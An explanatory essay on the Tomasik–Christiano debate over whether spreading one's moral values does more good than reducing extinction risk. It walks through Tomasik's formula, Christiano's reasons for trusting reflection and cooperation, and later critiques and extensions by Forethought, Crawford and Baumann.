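# Paul Christiano's "Against moral advocacy" and the debate over spreading values

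## The case for spreading values that Christiano answered

Values spreading, or moral advocacy, means trying to get more people to hold particular moral values. *Moral advocacy*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, covers the promotion of any values considered beneficial. The term therefore includes both animal campaigns and missionary work. The debate between Brian Tomasik and Paul Christiano is about a more ambitious version, changing what people value now in order to affect the far future. Most of the people who will ever live may exist in that future, which spans thousands of years or more.

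People who care about the far future have two broad ways to improve it. They can lower extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out (some authors also count any collapse that rules out a good far future), or they can try to change what future generations will value. Time spent on one can't be spent on the other, so it matters which does more good.

Tomasik (2013) argued in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, dated 6 April 2013, that people with unusual values can usually do more by winning converts than by helping humanity survive. By his own account, Tomasik worked on Bing's search results at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, then helped start the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a think tank that looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long-run future.

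Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, replied about ten weeks later. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he has since led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests), and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) thought it "far-fetched" that anyone could change society's values over the long term, but his main point was that such a change "would not be particularly desirable" even if someone could bring it about. Tomasik's essay is almost entirely about leverage, which only the first of these claims addresses. Tomasik takes a person's values as given and asks how that person can get the most of what they want.

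### Why survival may not be enough

Tomasik gives the example of Bob, who judges acts by their outcomes and wants the universe to contain as much as possible of something, Z. Bob expects his descendants to colonize space and turn whole solar systems into computers that could simulate vast amounts of Z. He concludes that the most important thing he can do is make sure humanity reaches that point.

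Bob has shown only that his descendants could make Z, not that they would want to. Tomasik compares this mistake to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is to conclude that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. If few people care about Z, survival alone will bring Bob very little of it.

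For his main case Tomasik set Z to utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. (Carl Shulman introduced a narrower word for this, "hedonium", in 2012. As the wiki entry *Hedonium* notes, "utilitronium" can also cover other things a utilitarian might value, such as satisfied preferences.) Bob is now a positive-leaning utilitarian, someone who gives more weight to creating happiness than a utilitarian focused on suffering would. He dreams of a universe filled with utilitronium. Tomasik thought most people would find that universe boring and pointless, and that some would call it a dystopia.

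Tomasik has mixed feelings about reducing extinction risk at all, because he thinks space colonization could produce astronomical amounts of suffering. In a 2013 thread on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, he wrote that he was not trying to promote utilitronium and cared more about preventing awful experiences. The essay argues from the values of people who do want a happy universe, rather than from his own.

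The verbal argument starts with the point that nearly everyone already wants humanity to survive, because they don't want to die or have their children or their life's work vanish. Their motives fall well short of what Bob thinks is at stake, but they are strong enough that governments will spend billions on safeguards. It is also hard to make survival more likely. By contrast, almost nobody is working to promote Bob's particular values, so one more person would do more good there, and the idea that happiness on that scale matters is probably not too hard to spread.

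Tomasik addressed the objection that if everybody wanted to prevent extinction, more money would be spent on it. He answered that much of the work is done under other names, such as biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation. He also expected spending to grow, because well over 99% of catastrophes would fall short of extinction and governments would react to the early ones.

The research organisation Forethought has a newer version of this argument that estimates the hidden demand in dollars. Forethought asks nearly the same opening question in *Introducing Better Futures*, using the terms Surviving and Flourishing, and makes the detailed case in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. On that basis, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in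 the country. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but Forethought finds no comparable demand for, say, putting the resources beyond the solar system to their best use.

Forethought concedes, however, that latent demand can also make the risk easier to reduce. If people already want to survive, it may be enough to tell them how large the danger is, which could be far easier than persuading them to want something they have never cared about. Tomasik would have to reply that lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. He did argue that reducing the risk is difficult in itself, because so much of it lies outside anyone's control.

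### The model

Tomasik also put the argument into algebra, with six quantities:

- N is the number of people competing to decide how the future looks.
- U is the number of them who want utilitronium. Tomasik guessed that U/N would stay below 10% even among rational post-humans.
- P is the probability that humans colonize space, which he put above 10% and perhaps above 40%.
- X is the percentage by which Bob's survival work raises P. (Tomasik speaks of reducing extinction risk by X%, but his algebra treats X as a proportional gain in P.)
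- Y is the percentage by which Bob's advocacy raises U.
- E is the worth to Bob of a colonized future without utilitronium, on a scale where an empty universe scores 0 and a universe full of utilitronium scores 1.

Suppose first that E is zero, so Bob gets nothing from a future built by other people. If humans colonize space, either his side has a U/N chance of deciding the outcome, assuming every competitor is equally likely to win, or the competitors divide the resources in proportion to their numbers and his side gets a U/N share. In both cases, the expected value of the future to Bob is P × U/N.

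Raising one factor of a product by some percentage raises the whole product by the same percentage, so survival work gains Bob X%, advocacy gains him Y%, and he should pick whichever is larger. Tomasik thought a multi-million-dollar organisation working to prevent extinction would be lucky to achieve X = 0.1%, while a similar organisation promoting utilitronium might plausibly achieve a Y of 1%, 5% or 10%. He offered no campaign or survey in support of these guesses.

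Now let E be greater than zero. A surviving humanity is worth U/N to Bob from the share that becomes utilitronium, plus roughly E from everything else. The gain from survival work is X × P × (U/N + E). The gain from advocacy is still about Y × P × U/N, because E is so small that Bob loses almost nothing when utilitronium displaces an ordinary future. Dividing the first by the second gives:

**survival work ÷ values spreading = (X/Y) × [1 + E/(U/N)]**

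Survival work is the better choice if the result is above 1, and advocacy is better if it is below 1. The result does not depend on P, so Bob does not need to know how likely space colonization is. The term in square brackets is a bonus for survival work, which protects ordinary futures as well as the one Bob prefers. The bonus is larger when Bob has fewer supporters.

Tomasik tried the formula with U/N = 0.00001 and E = 0.0001. If 500 million people are seriously competing to shape the future, only 5,000 of them are on Bob's side. E/(U/N) is then 10, and the ratio is 11X/Y. With X = 0.1% and Y = 5%, the ratio is 0.22, so values spreading comes out ahead by about 4.5 to 1. Five percent of 5,000 is only 250 converts, which seems a modest goal for a multi-million-dollar organisation. Tomasik thought X/Y might be 1/1000 or lower with so few initial supporters. If X is still 0.1%, a value of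 1/1000 means Y = 100%, or doubling the number of supporters.

The verdict moves a good deal within the ranges he himself gave. Here U/N stays at 0.00001 and X at 0.1%:

| E | Y | Ratio | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.02 | Values spreading, 50 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.11 | Values spreading, about 9 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 0.22 | Values spreading, about 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1.1 | Survival work, narrowly |
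| 0.001 | 5% | 2.02 | Survival work, about 2 to 1 |

The advantage also shrinks as Bob's side grows. Tomasik imagined 50 million utilitronium supporters among the 500 million. An organisation that added 50,000 more would raise U by only 0.1%, no better than he expected from survival work.

The size of Bob's movement matters because it changes how much he gains from humanity's survival, not because of how hard converts are to find. Each convert adds P/N to his expected value, whether the movement has 5,000 members or 50 million. With 50 million allies, Bob can expect a tenth of a colonized universe to be used as he wants, so a slightly better chance that humanity survives to colonize it is worth as much to him as 50,000 new recruits. With 5,000 allies, he gains little by protecting humanity, because a surviving humanity will build almost nothing he wants.

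### The two inputs that decide it

The comparison therefore depends heavily on E, the value Bob places on the futures other people would choose. Tomasik put it at probably less than 0.001, reasoning that utilitronium would produce happiness orders of magnitude more efficiently than whatever post-humans would otherwise run on their computers. With X at 0.1% and Y at 5%, the two strategies break even when E is about 0.0005, which is within his range. E is a fact about Bob's values, so no study of campaigns or catastrophes could settle it. Tomasik's numbers do not favour advocacy for someone who thinks an ordinary flourishing civilization would be even a hundredth as good as the best possible one.

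Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without assuming such an extreme value. Its model also multiplies two factors, the chance of surviving this century and the expected value of the future if we do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival is 80% and the expected value given survival is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while eliminating the shortfall in quality would gain 72%. Raising the expected value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

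That makes improving the future look enormously valuable, but it does not justify Bob's plan. The value covers every way of making a surviving civilization better, including stopping a small group from seizing power and deciding well how to govern space. A participant in the Felicifia thread made the same point against Tomasik in 2013, arguing that survival should be compared with anything that improves life given survival, perhaps just a kind habit that spreads from person to person. Tomasik replied that most people don't see utilitronium as good, unlike holding a door open, and that he could think of no indirect method likely to promote it better per dollar than direct advocacy. He may be right, but this only helps people who want utilitronium. Forethought says tractability is where its own case would probably fail.

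The other input is how much of Y lasts. In a footnote, Tomasik explained that U/N is the share of supporters in the far future, when people will make the decisions, not today. Bob's 250 converts therefore count only to the extent that they increase the number of supporters centuries later. If a fraction r of the gain survives, the ratio in the worked example becomes 0.22/r, so spreading values is the worse option if less than 22% of the gain survives.

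Tomasik granted that forces outside anyone's control may largely determine how much support utilitronium gets, and that any gain in support might fade. He still thought a lasting change of a few percent was plausible, partly because future institutions might lock in their values. He also assumed that smarter descendants would not arrive at Bob's values on their own.

### If everyone reasoned this way

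The same algebra applies to goals other than utilitronium. Tomasik listed other people who could use it, including an egoist who wants the future to hold as many happy copies of himself as possible and a Christian who would simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that regard Jesus as their savior. The same advice applies to anyone with a rare value and a low opinion of the alternatives. The free-rider objection is that if they all follow it, each will promote a pet cause and leave the work of keeping humanity alive to somebody else.

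Tomasik thought it might be an important consideration for people who favour space colonization, but he doubted that it changed the answer. He argued that if every effective altruist dropped work on preventing extinction overnight, the total probability of extinction would hardly change, because it depends mostly on Darwinian, economic and geopolitical forces. The general public would not follow them, because most people care about themselves and their grandchildren, and an argument about optimizing distant galaxies would not change that.

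Tomasik then supposed that nine friends with other values copy Bob and leave extinction work for their own causes. Extinction work would then lose ten times what Bob alone would have contributed. Tomasik thought this much influence was implausible in most cases, and that values spreading might be 10 or 100 times as effective as extinction work anyway. A thinker as prominent as the philosopher Nick Bostrom might draw a hundred people away from extinction work, but someone that persuasive could also win dozens of new supporters for utilitronium.

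The first of these replies is the strongest, but it works only if the whole movement's efforts barely affect the risk of extinction, which is a bleak thing to believe about a cause many of its members have chosen. The replies also address only one problem with everyone reasoning like Bob, which is that survival work goes undone. They leave out how the egoist, the Christian and the utilitarian affect one another's prospects when all three recruit. Tomasik later added a note at the top of the essay saying that he now disagreed with part of it and that Christiano's post had helped persuade him.

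## Why Christiano trusted reflection, and who disagrees

Christiano published *Against moral advocacy* on his blog, Rational Altruist, on 13 June 2013. The post argues against trying to make people care more about, for example, animals, God or their ancestors in the hope that later generations will inherit the change and it will eventually affect how society uses its resources. Christiano objected mainly to the goal rather than the odds of reaching it, so if he was right, even a campaigner certain to succeed would have little reason to start.

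Two of his reasons concern what happens when people think harder about what they value. He expected values to converge, partly because human values do not range very widely in the first place. He was also optimistic about reflection, the process by which people revise their values through argument, evidence and experience. (A further argument, in favour of "being nice", is about cooperating with people who hold other values.) Taken together with a post he had written that February, the case from reflection goes roughly like this:

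1. Human values are not spread very widely.
2. Reflection brings them closer together.
3. Much of what still separates one person's values from other people's is an accident of upbringing or circumstance, and that person has little reason to insist on it.
4. So a future that runs on other people's considered values is nearly as good, by that person's own lights, as a future that runs on theirs.

People don't have to agree about everything in the end for this to work. Their remaining disagreements just have to be cheap.

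### Why the patient might inherit the future

It also matters who will be making the decisions, which Christiano discussed in the February post. He thought kindness could survive evolutionary competition, contrary to the common fear that only the selfish would remain. He reasoned that someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals as someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself.

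Christiano gave two reasons why selfishness did well in the past, both of which could stop applying. The first is that animals, including people, rarely reason backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that spread were those with a built-in urge to multiply. The second is that values are passed on imperfectly. Children form their own, and a foundation that hires new staff drifts back towards the values of whoever is available to hire. If one generation could choose the values of the next directly, as he thought machine intelligence might allow, people who cared about the distant future would gain ground on everyone else, much as patient investors end up with more of the money. He summarised the idea as "What natural selection selects for is patience", a line quoted in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024), a critique on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website.

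Christiano called what patient people would want an empirical question that he was not well placed to answer, and his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. He expected patient people's preferences to resemble the moral views people already profess, with plenty of disagreement that would narrow on reflection. If they also bargained successfully, he thought the resulting mixture would be worse than his own values, judged by those values, by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not a factor of 1,000.

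Christiano had two further reasons for optimism. His strong instinct for reciprocity made him more supportive of his peers' values, and he gave less weight to the more accidental parts of his own. He was happier to accept values that came from his biology than values that came from his childhood, and least happy to accept those that depended on his blood sugar that day.

Christiano acknowledged that all this depended on his forecast that altruism was likely to win out. If he had thought it unlikely, he would have wanted to make it more likely. Even in February he thought it was worth trying to spread altruism faster, mostly because this might make disruptions less likely.

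### What a factor of ten does to Tomasik's formula

This estimate can stand in for E in Tomasik's formula, the value to Bob of an ordinary future as a fraction of one full of utilitronium. Tomasik put it below 0.001. A future worse than one's own ideal by a factor of 10 has an E of 0.1. Neither man ran the sum, but with Tomasik's other numbers unchanged (X = 0.1%, Y = 5%, U/N = 0.00001) it comes out as

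**(0.1% ÷ 5%) × [1 + 0.1 ÷ 0.00001] ≈ 200**

Survival work now comes out ahead by about 200 to 1, whereas at E = 0.0001 it was behind by about 4.5 to 1. The true ratio is about 220 to 1, because Tomasik's shortcut ignores the ordinary futures that utilitronium displaces, which now have some value. Even a factor of 1,000, which Christiano thought too pessimistic, leaves survival work ahead by 2 to 1.

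He attached conditions to his estimate. But the two strategies break even when E is about 0.0005, so Bob would only need to give Christiano's future a 0.5% chance, provided that every other future had zero rather than negative value.

Christiano was judging by his own values, and Bob, who wants utilitronium and very little else, might judge the same future to be nearly worthless, so none of this shows that Tomasik miscalculated. Christiano and Tomasik mainly disagree about E, and most objections to Christiano are reasons to think E is lower than he supposed.

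The factor of 10 supports Christiano's claim that a person's time is better spent on survival, but it does not rule out that a change in values would be "particularly desirable". If the future is worth a tenth of the ideal, someone who could convert the whole world would make it ten times better. To show that this change is not particularly desirable, Christiano needs the third step, that the missing nine-tenths mostly reflects accidents he has little reason to insist on. Someone who is attached to their values, accidents included, can accept his forecast and still wish that everyone agreed with them.

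### Patient people with bad values

Tomasik objected to the forecast itself. Organisms have to become more intelligent to survive, because they all have to cope with the same real world. He saw no similar pressure pushing them towards the things he cares about. Tastes in art, religion and ethics have drifted in many directions, and he thought his values would probably remain those of a tiny minority or vanish without advocates.

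Selection for patience is only a partial answer to him. It gives a reason to expect that people who care about the future will control it, but patient people can have almost any values.

Crawford turns this into a model. It uses the replicator equation, which biologists use to track how competing types spread through a population:

**dx/dt = x(f − f̄)**

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. Suppose that 1% of people are patient and share Christiano's values, which spread at a rate of 1.5. Everyone else is short-sighted, and their values spread at a rate of 1. The patient group makes up about 60% of the population after ten steps and approaches 100% in the long run. This is the sort of result Christiano had in mind.

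Crawford then adds fanatics, such as religious extremists or ethnic supremacists, who also care intensely about the future. They start at 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The people with good values rise to just over 20% and then decline, because by that point the fanatics make up about half the population. In this equation, whichever group keeps the highest rate eventually takes over, even if other groups start out larger.

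Crawford admits that no fanatical movement is likely to stay ahead forever, but he thinks it just as unlikely that people with good values would always outpace every such movement. He argues that fanaticism spreads quickly when people are frightened and want to belong to a group, citing the Crusades, Nazism and Maoism. Fanatics may also have influence out of proportion to their numbers because they are more willing to seize power. In Christiano's favour, Crawford grants that people with good values tend to reason better and cooperate more.

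The rates in the model are invented, so we can't use it to predict which group will win. I think a more serious problem follows from Christiano's own mechanism. Failure to pass on values intact has helped keep fanaticism in check, since the children of zealots often turn out to be ordinary people. A technology that let patient altruists pass on their values intact would let patient zealots do the same, and the zealots would not want to leave their successors free to reflect.

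Crawford also doubts that patient people will win. People who think carefully about the long term know how badly a drastic act could go and that they might later reject their present values, so they may hesitate while someone with no interest in the distant future changes it anyway. His example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

### What today's agreement is worth

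Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people might differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could bring them together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts this, and also that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But it finds little reason in either point to expect most people to converge on the same idea of a good future.

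Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on wanting them even if their ultimate goals differ. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both favour curing diseases. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in that.

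Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church ended polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Forethought thinks humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of our values now may tell us little about where they would end up after much more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. The possibility that reflection could drive values apart in this way goes directly against Christiano's second step, in which reflection shrinks the differences.

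Past moral progress is also weak evidence. People today judge the past by modern values, so it is natural that history seems to them to have been moving towards those values.

People may not want to reflect. Advanced AI could give everyone a moral adviser available at any time, but people might use it the way politicians already use advisers, choosing ones who share their outlook and asking them how to carry it out. Most people would also still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

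Getting richer won't necessarily make people more altruistic either. There is a decent argument that it should, since most people can usefully spend only so much on themselves. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return.

Christiano can reply that he predicted a modest loss, not full agreement. Whether the loss is modest depends on how quickly value falls as a future departs from the ideal. Forethought thinks it falls quickly, so people who agree about most things could still each lose most of what they want.

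Even so, its estimate is close to Christiano's. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, largely because groups that never agree might still trade. He measures against the best achievable future rather than Bob's tastes, but an E of 0.05 would still put survival work ahead by about 100 to 1.

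### Minds that take no part

Christiano's argument is about people who can reason, bargain and object. Some advocates of moral circle expansion, who want moral concern to cover all sentient beings, worry about minds that can do none of these things. A future civilization might use vast numbers of such minds for labour, experiments or entertainment. A program that runs an asteroid mine might be able to suffer but have no face or voice that would lead anyone to suspect it.

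Many groups of people won better treatment by demanding it. Forethought points out that the roughly 200 million chickens humans slaughter each day cannot do this, and that designers could build digital minds that never complain. If past progress depended on victims speaking up, it could stop short of those who can't. Cooperation doesn't help them much either, because they can't bargain, so the powerful have nothing to gain by trying to make a deal with them.

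*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* takes a more hopeful view. It finds that simply projecting the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals into the future leaves unclear whether sentient life should spread to other planets, but it predicts that future agents will value much the same things we do. That would be reassuring if those agents also recognized every mind that could be harmed.

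Few people hold a narrow moral circle as a deep conviction, so a little reflection might be enough to widen it, which supports Christiano's view. But somebody has to raise the question, and it is hard to design a process of reflection that is sure to end in concern for all sentient beings. Anyone who builds in that result has already decided which values should win, and is close to doing what Christiano advised against.

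This objection could undermine the calculation more than the others, because it can make E negative. A 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 is cancelled out by a 10% chance of a future worth −0.9. If E falls below −0.00001 and Tomasik's other numbers stay the same, the term in square brackets also becomes negative, which means that survival work does harm by Bob's values.

### Whether the argument needs moral realism

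Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If it is true, convergence is easy to explain, because careful thinkers would be discovering the same facts. But Forethought notes that the true morality might strike most people as alien. They could believe it without acting on it, or avoid learning it so they would not have to change.

If there are no such facts, there is much less to guide reflection. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Forethought argues that shared human nature is far too weak to bring them to the same answers.

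That is a problem for Christiano, but also for Tomasik. If people who start with similar values drift apart when they reflect, Bob's converts will too, unless they stop reflecting. He could recruit 250 people to the cause of utilitronium and find that, after long thought, most of them wanted to build something he considered worthless.

Christiano accepted that all his values were contingent, but cared less about the more accidental ones. His argument therefore doesn't rely on moral realism, but it does depend on an attitude to one's own values that not everyone shares. Tomasik made this point to a utilitarian who believed that most objections to utilitarianism came from cognitive biases and would fade once people corrected them. He replied that one person's bias is another person's basic value, and that many people who study these biases closely are not utilitarians of that kind. He said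 spreading values looks much less promising to anyone who wants whatever smart, rational people would want after long thought, and more appealing to someone who cares about the values they happen to have now, however arbitrary.

A commenter in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether you should become less sure of your values, or even partly adopt the majority's, if two-thirds of humanity still disagreed with you after thorough reflection. Christiano's attitude suggests that you should, at least a little. Someone who feels no inclination to do so isn't making a logical mistake, and his argument is unlikely to persuade them.

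Someone who doubts that values will converge can still act as though they might. Forethought compares a world where almost nobody's values converge with one where many humans, aliens and AIs would arrive at similar values. It thinks less of the idea that humans would converge with one another but not with other minds, which is the closest to what Christiano described. Suppose that in the first world you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all of it. Multiplying your power by 100 would gain you about a millionth of that full value. In the second world, with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of its potential, you could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to it could raise the chance by more than that.

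The comparison favours working on survival, or on the future's general quality, over gathering power for one's own values. But this holds only for people who think broad convergence has a reasonable chance of being true. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million would have no reason to follow the advice.

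## Whether promoting your own values is a contest that everyone loses

Christiano's second argument would hold even if people's values never converged. People who care about the future can try to make it better for everyone, or they can try to shift it towards their own values. If they all try to shift it, much of their effort cancels out, and they would have done better to work on something they all wanted. Christiano described this as a choice between making the pie bigger and taking a bigger share of it.

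*Considerations for growing the pie*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, quotes Christiano's case at length and adds to it. The post is part of a series that Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) began with *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*.

### Two groups and one future

Here is an example made up for this report. If humanity survives, which has an 80% chance of happening, two groups will each control 50 of the 100 units of resources in the future. Each group has time either to raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points or to run a campaign that wins 5 units from the other group. If both campaign, their gains cancel out. Each group cares only about its own units, and the table shows the expected number for each.

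| | The other group works on survival | The other group campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **Your group works on survival** | 42 | 36.9 |
| **Your group campaigns** | 45.1 | 40 |

If both groups work on survival, each has an 84% chance of 50 units, for an expected value of 42. If only one group campaigns, it has an 82% chance of 55 units, for an expected value of 45.1. Each group does better by campaigning whatever the other does, so both campaign and end up with 40 instead of 42. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and refer to the selfish choice as defection.

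The argument shows only that everyone is worse off if everyone tries to win people over. The lone campaigner still gets the best result in the table, so winning people over could be desirable for the group that does it. This conclusion is weaker than the one Christiano drew from reflection, that a person has little reason to want the change in the first place.

Now suppose each group thinks a unit in the other's hands is worth 80% as much as a unit in its own. If the other group works on survival, working on survival is worth 75.6 and campaigning 74.6. If the other group campaigns, working on survival is worth 73 and campaigning 72. Survival work is now better whatever the other group does, so the dilemma is gone. With these numbers, survival work becomes the better choice once each group values the other's units at more than about 61% of its own.

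Christiano estimates that a future shaped by other people's values would be worth about a tenth as much as one shaped by his own, which is far below 61%. That estimate was high enough to favour survival work for a group as small as Bob's, but a group that already expects to control half the future would still be tempted to campaign, so it needs some other reason not to.

### Why give up the extra units

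One of Christiano's reasons is that people would want both groups to work on survival if they didn't yet know which group they would belong to. He thought this reason should count even for someone who now knows they won't share in the gains.

He also asked what you would do if your opponent were a perfect copy of you, created a few seconds ago. The copy reasons as you do, so it will probably choose whatever you choose, and you are really choosing between 42 and 40. He then asked how long the two of you would have to live apart before you defected. Puzzles like this led him to take alternatives to standard decision theory very seriously. He said he would often cooperate without a realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate, and that the reasoning might apply even more strongly to groups.

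How far this argument applies depends on how alike the groups are. If you treat your own decision as evidence about theirs, survival work is the better choice in the example only when the chance that they choose as you do is above about 80%. That is easy to believe if the other party is a fresh copy of you, but much harder if one of you is a utilitarian and the other a missionary. In the original essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik had already judged that his decisions were probably too weakly correlated with other people's for this to work, and he suggested building institutions that would make cooperation worthwhile. *Considerations for growing the pie* leans the other way. It argues that your behaviour is also correlated with that of aliens in other universes, partly because they may be simulating you, though it leaves open whether this is a strong consideration.

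A more ordinary reason to cooperate is that most contests are repeated. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) cited the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma competed. The successful strategies never defected first but retaliated when others did. Tomasik concluded that people who want to reduce suffering should offer to help other groups first and stop for a while if they get nothing back. He recognised that a race to control the first artificial general intelligence would be closer to a single round, although the competitors would have many chances to cooperate or defect along the way.

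Christiano's practical argument doesn't depend on decision theory. He was glad to work on a cause that most people thought was good, because they would be more willing to approve his projects and help with them. He thought this effect was large, since much of what altruists can achieve depends on support from the rest of the world. In the example, though, a group that cared only about its own units would prefer survival work only if outside help raised each group's 2 points of extra survival to about 9.

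There is also a risk of being exploited. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* argues that the people who get to the top tend to be the ones who urge everyone else to grow the pie while they arrange to take it. Some institutions guard against this, such as free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who helped write the code. The post accepts that some effort should probably go into claiming your own share, and it counts preventing a human takeover as a way of growing the pie. But it warns against assuming that you or your friends would use power well, and recommends thinking of your friends as well-meaning peers who may go on disagreeing with you about important things.

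### Tomasik's change of mind

Tomasik resisted Christiano's arguments at first. He later wrote in the note at the top of his essay on Reducing Suffering that he disagreed with the essay "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". He still approved of using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thought they should welcome. But he gave up purely self-promotional values spreading, because it uses resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

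Brian Tomasik did not concede that other people's values were nearly as good as his own. Six weeks after Christiano's post, he wrote the first version of *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which argues that compromise makes sense even if you care nothing for what the other factions want.

His main example is a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wild habitats to end that suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control of the future and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50. But the ecologists may care most about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals. The two sides could agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything. If each side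 thinks this deal is about 60% as good as total victory, both get 60 for certain.

Tomasik accepted that the terms of a deal would depend on each side's power, since neither would take less than it could expect from fighting on. In his example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He used a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. On the trade-off curve he chose for illustration, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. To expect 34 from a fight, the welfarists would have to raise their chance of winning by 70%, from 20% to 34%, which is far more than the 1% to 10% that Tomasik had thought a campaign might add to Bob's side.

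If a group's power determines the terms it gets, though, it still benefits from recruiting before bargaining starts. Tomasik thought the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle early for too little, just as a startup's founders might refuse to sell too soon. Any group that expects to grow can reason the same way, and then groups compete for supporters before the deal, which is the contest Christiano wanted to avoid.

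To prevent that, the groups would have to make a deal about campaigning itself. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. He suggested that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or may be unwilling to admit that its dollars do less than its opponent's. He also cited a LessWrong comment suggesting that people may sometimes make political donations more to show which side they are on than to change policy.

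Some people also have more to gain from a deal than others. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself needs only a tiny part of the universe, so she should trade a slim chance of controlling everything for a near-certainty of getting that part. Bob wants as much utilitronium as possible, so half the universe for certain is worth no more to him than a 50% chance of all of it. He gains from a deal only if he gets things he can use better than the other side can, such as stars for energy in return for planets. Tomasik also imagined a kind of person, which he thought was rare, who would rather fight than accept half. This person thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, so with M units of matter, a 50% chance of everything is worth M²/2 to them and a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4.

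Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful about trade than about agreement. Most people could get nearly everything they want from a small part of the resources in space, which would leave the rest for people whose wants have no such limit. But trade can't do much if one group has already taken all the power, because that group doesn't need to trade with anyone. It also can't produce a very good future if nobody with anything to trade is aiming for one.

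Forethought also worries about threats. A group could threaten to create something that others find abhorrent unless they meet its demands, and even a small chance that it would carry out the threat could wipe out much of the gains from trade. So a world where many groups bargain freely can be dangerous even if nobody controls it.

### Whether advocacy takes anything from anyone

Some critics deny that moral advocacy is a contest. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Tobias Baumann argued that promoting effective altruism or a wider moral circle probably harms nobody, because people who disagree with these ideas should be more or less indifferent to their spread, especially if the converts would otherwise have been egoists. He also argued that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise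 total welfare. He concluded that even purely promoting one's own values benefits people overall unless the values are completely opposed.

The conclusion doesn't follow. In the two-group example, suppose again that each group values the other's units at 80% of its own. If 5 units change hands and humanity survives, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If each group values the other's units at only 20%, the winner gains 4 and the loser loses 4. The transfer is zero-sum in both cases, and having similar values only lowers the stakes.

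A transfer can produce a net gain if one side cares much more than the other. Suppose animal advocates value other people's units at 20% of their own, while everyone else values the advocates' units at 95%. If a unit in each group's own hands matters equally, then when 5 units move to the advocates, the advocates gain 4 and the others lose only 0.25. Supporters of moral circle expansion can therefore reply that few people are deeply attached to a narrow moral circle, which is a better reply than Baumann's. But people with no firm view on the moral status of chickens may still mind giving up cheap eggs.

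Not everyone wants the supposedly shared projects, either. Work on AI alignment has opponents too, and Tomasik had serious reservations about space colonization, which survival makes possible. If a group thinks the other side's share of the future is as bad as its own share is good, an equally divided future has no net value to that group, so it gains nothing by making that future more likely. Christiano's argument needs a project that nearly everyone wants, and some people with unusual values don't want to promote human survival. Tomasik thought promoting compromise itself was a better candidate.

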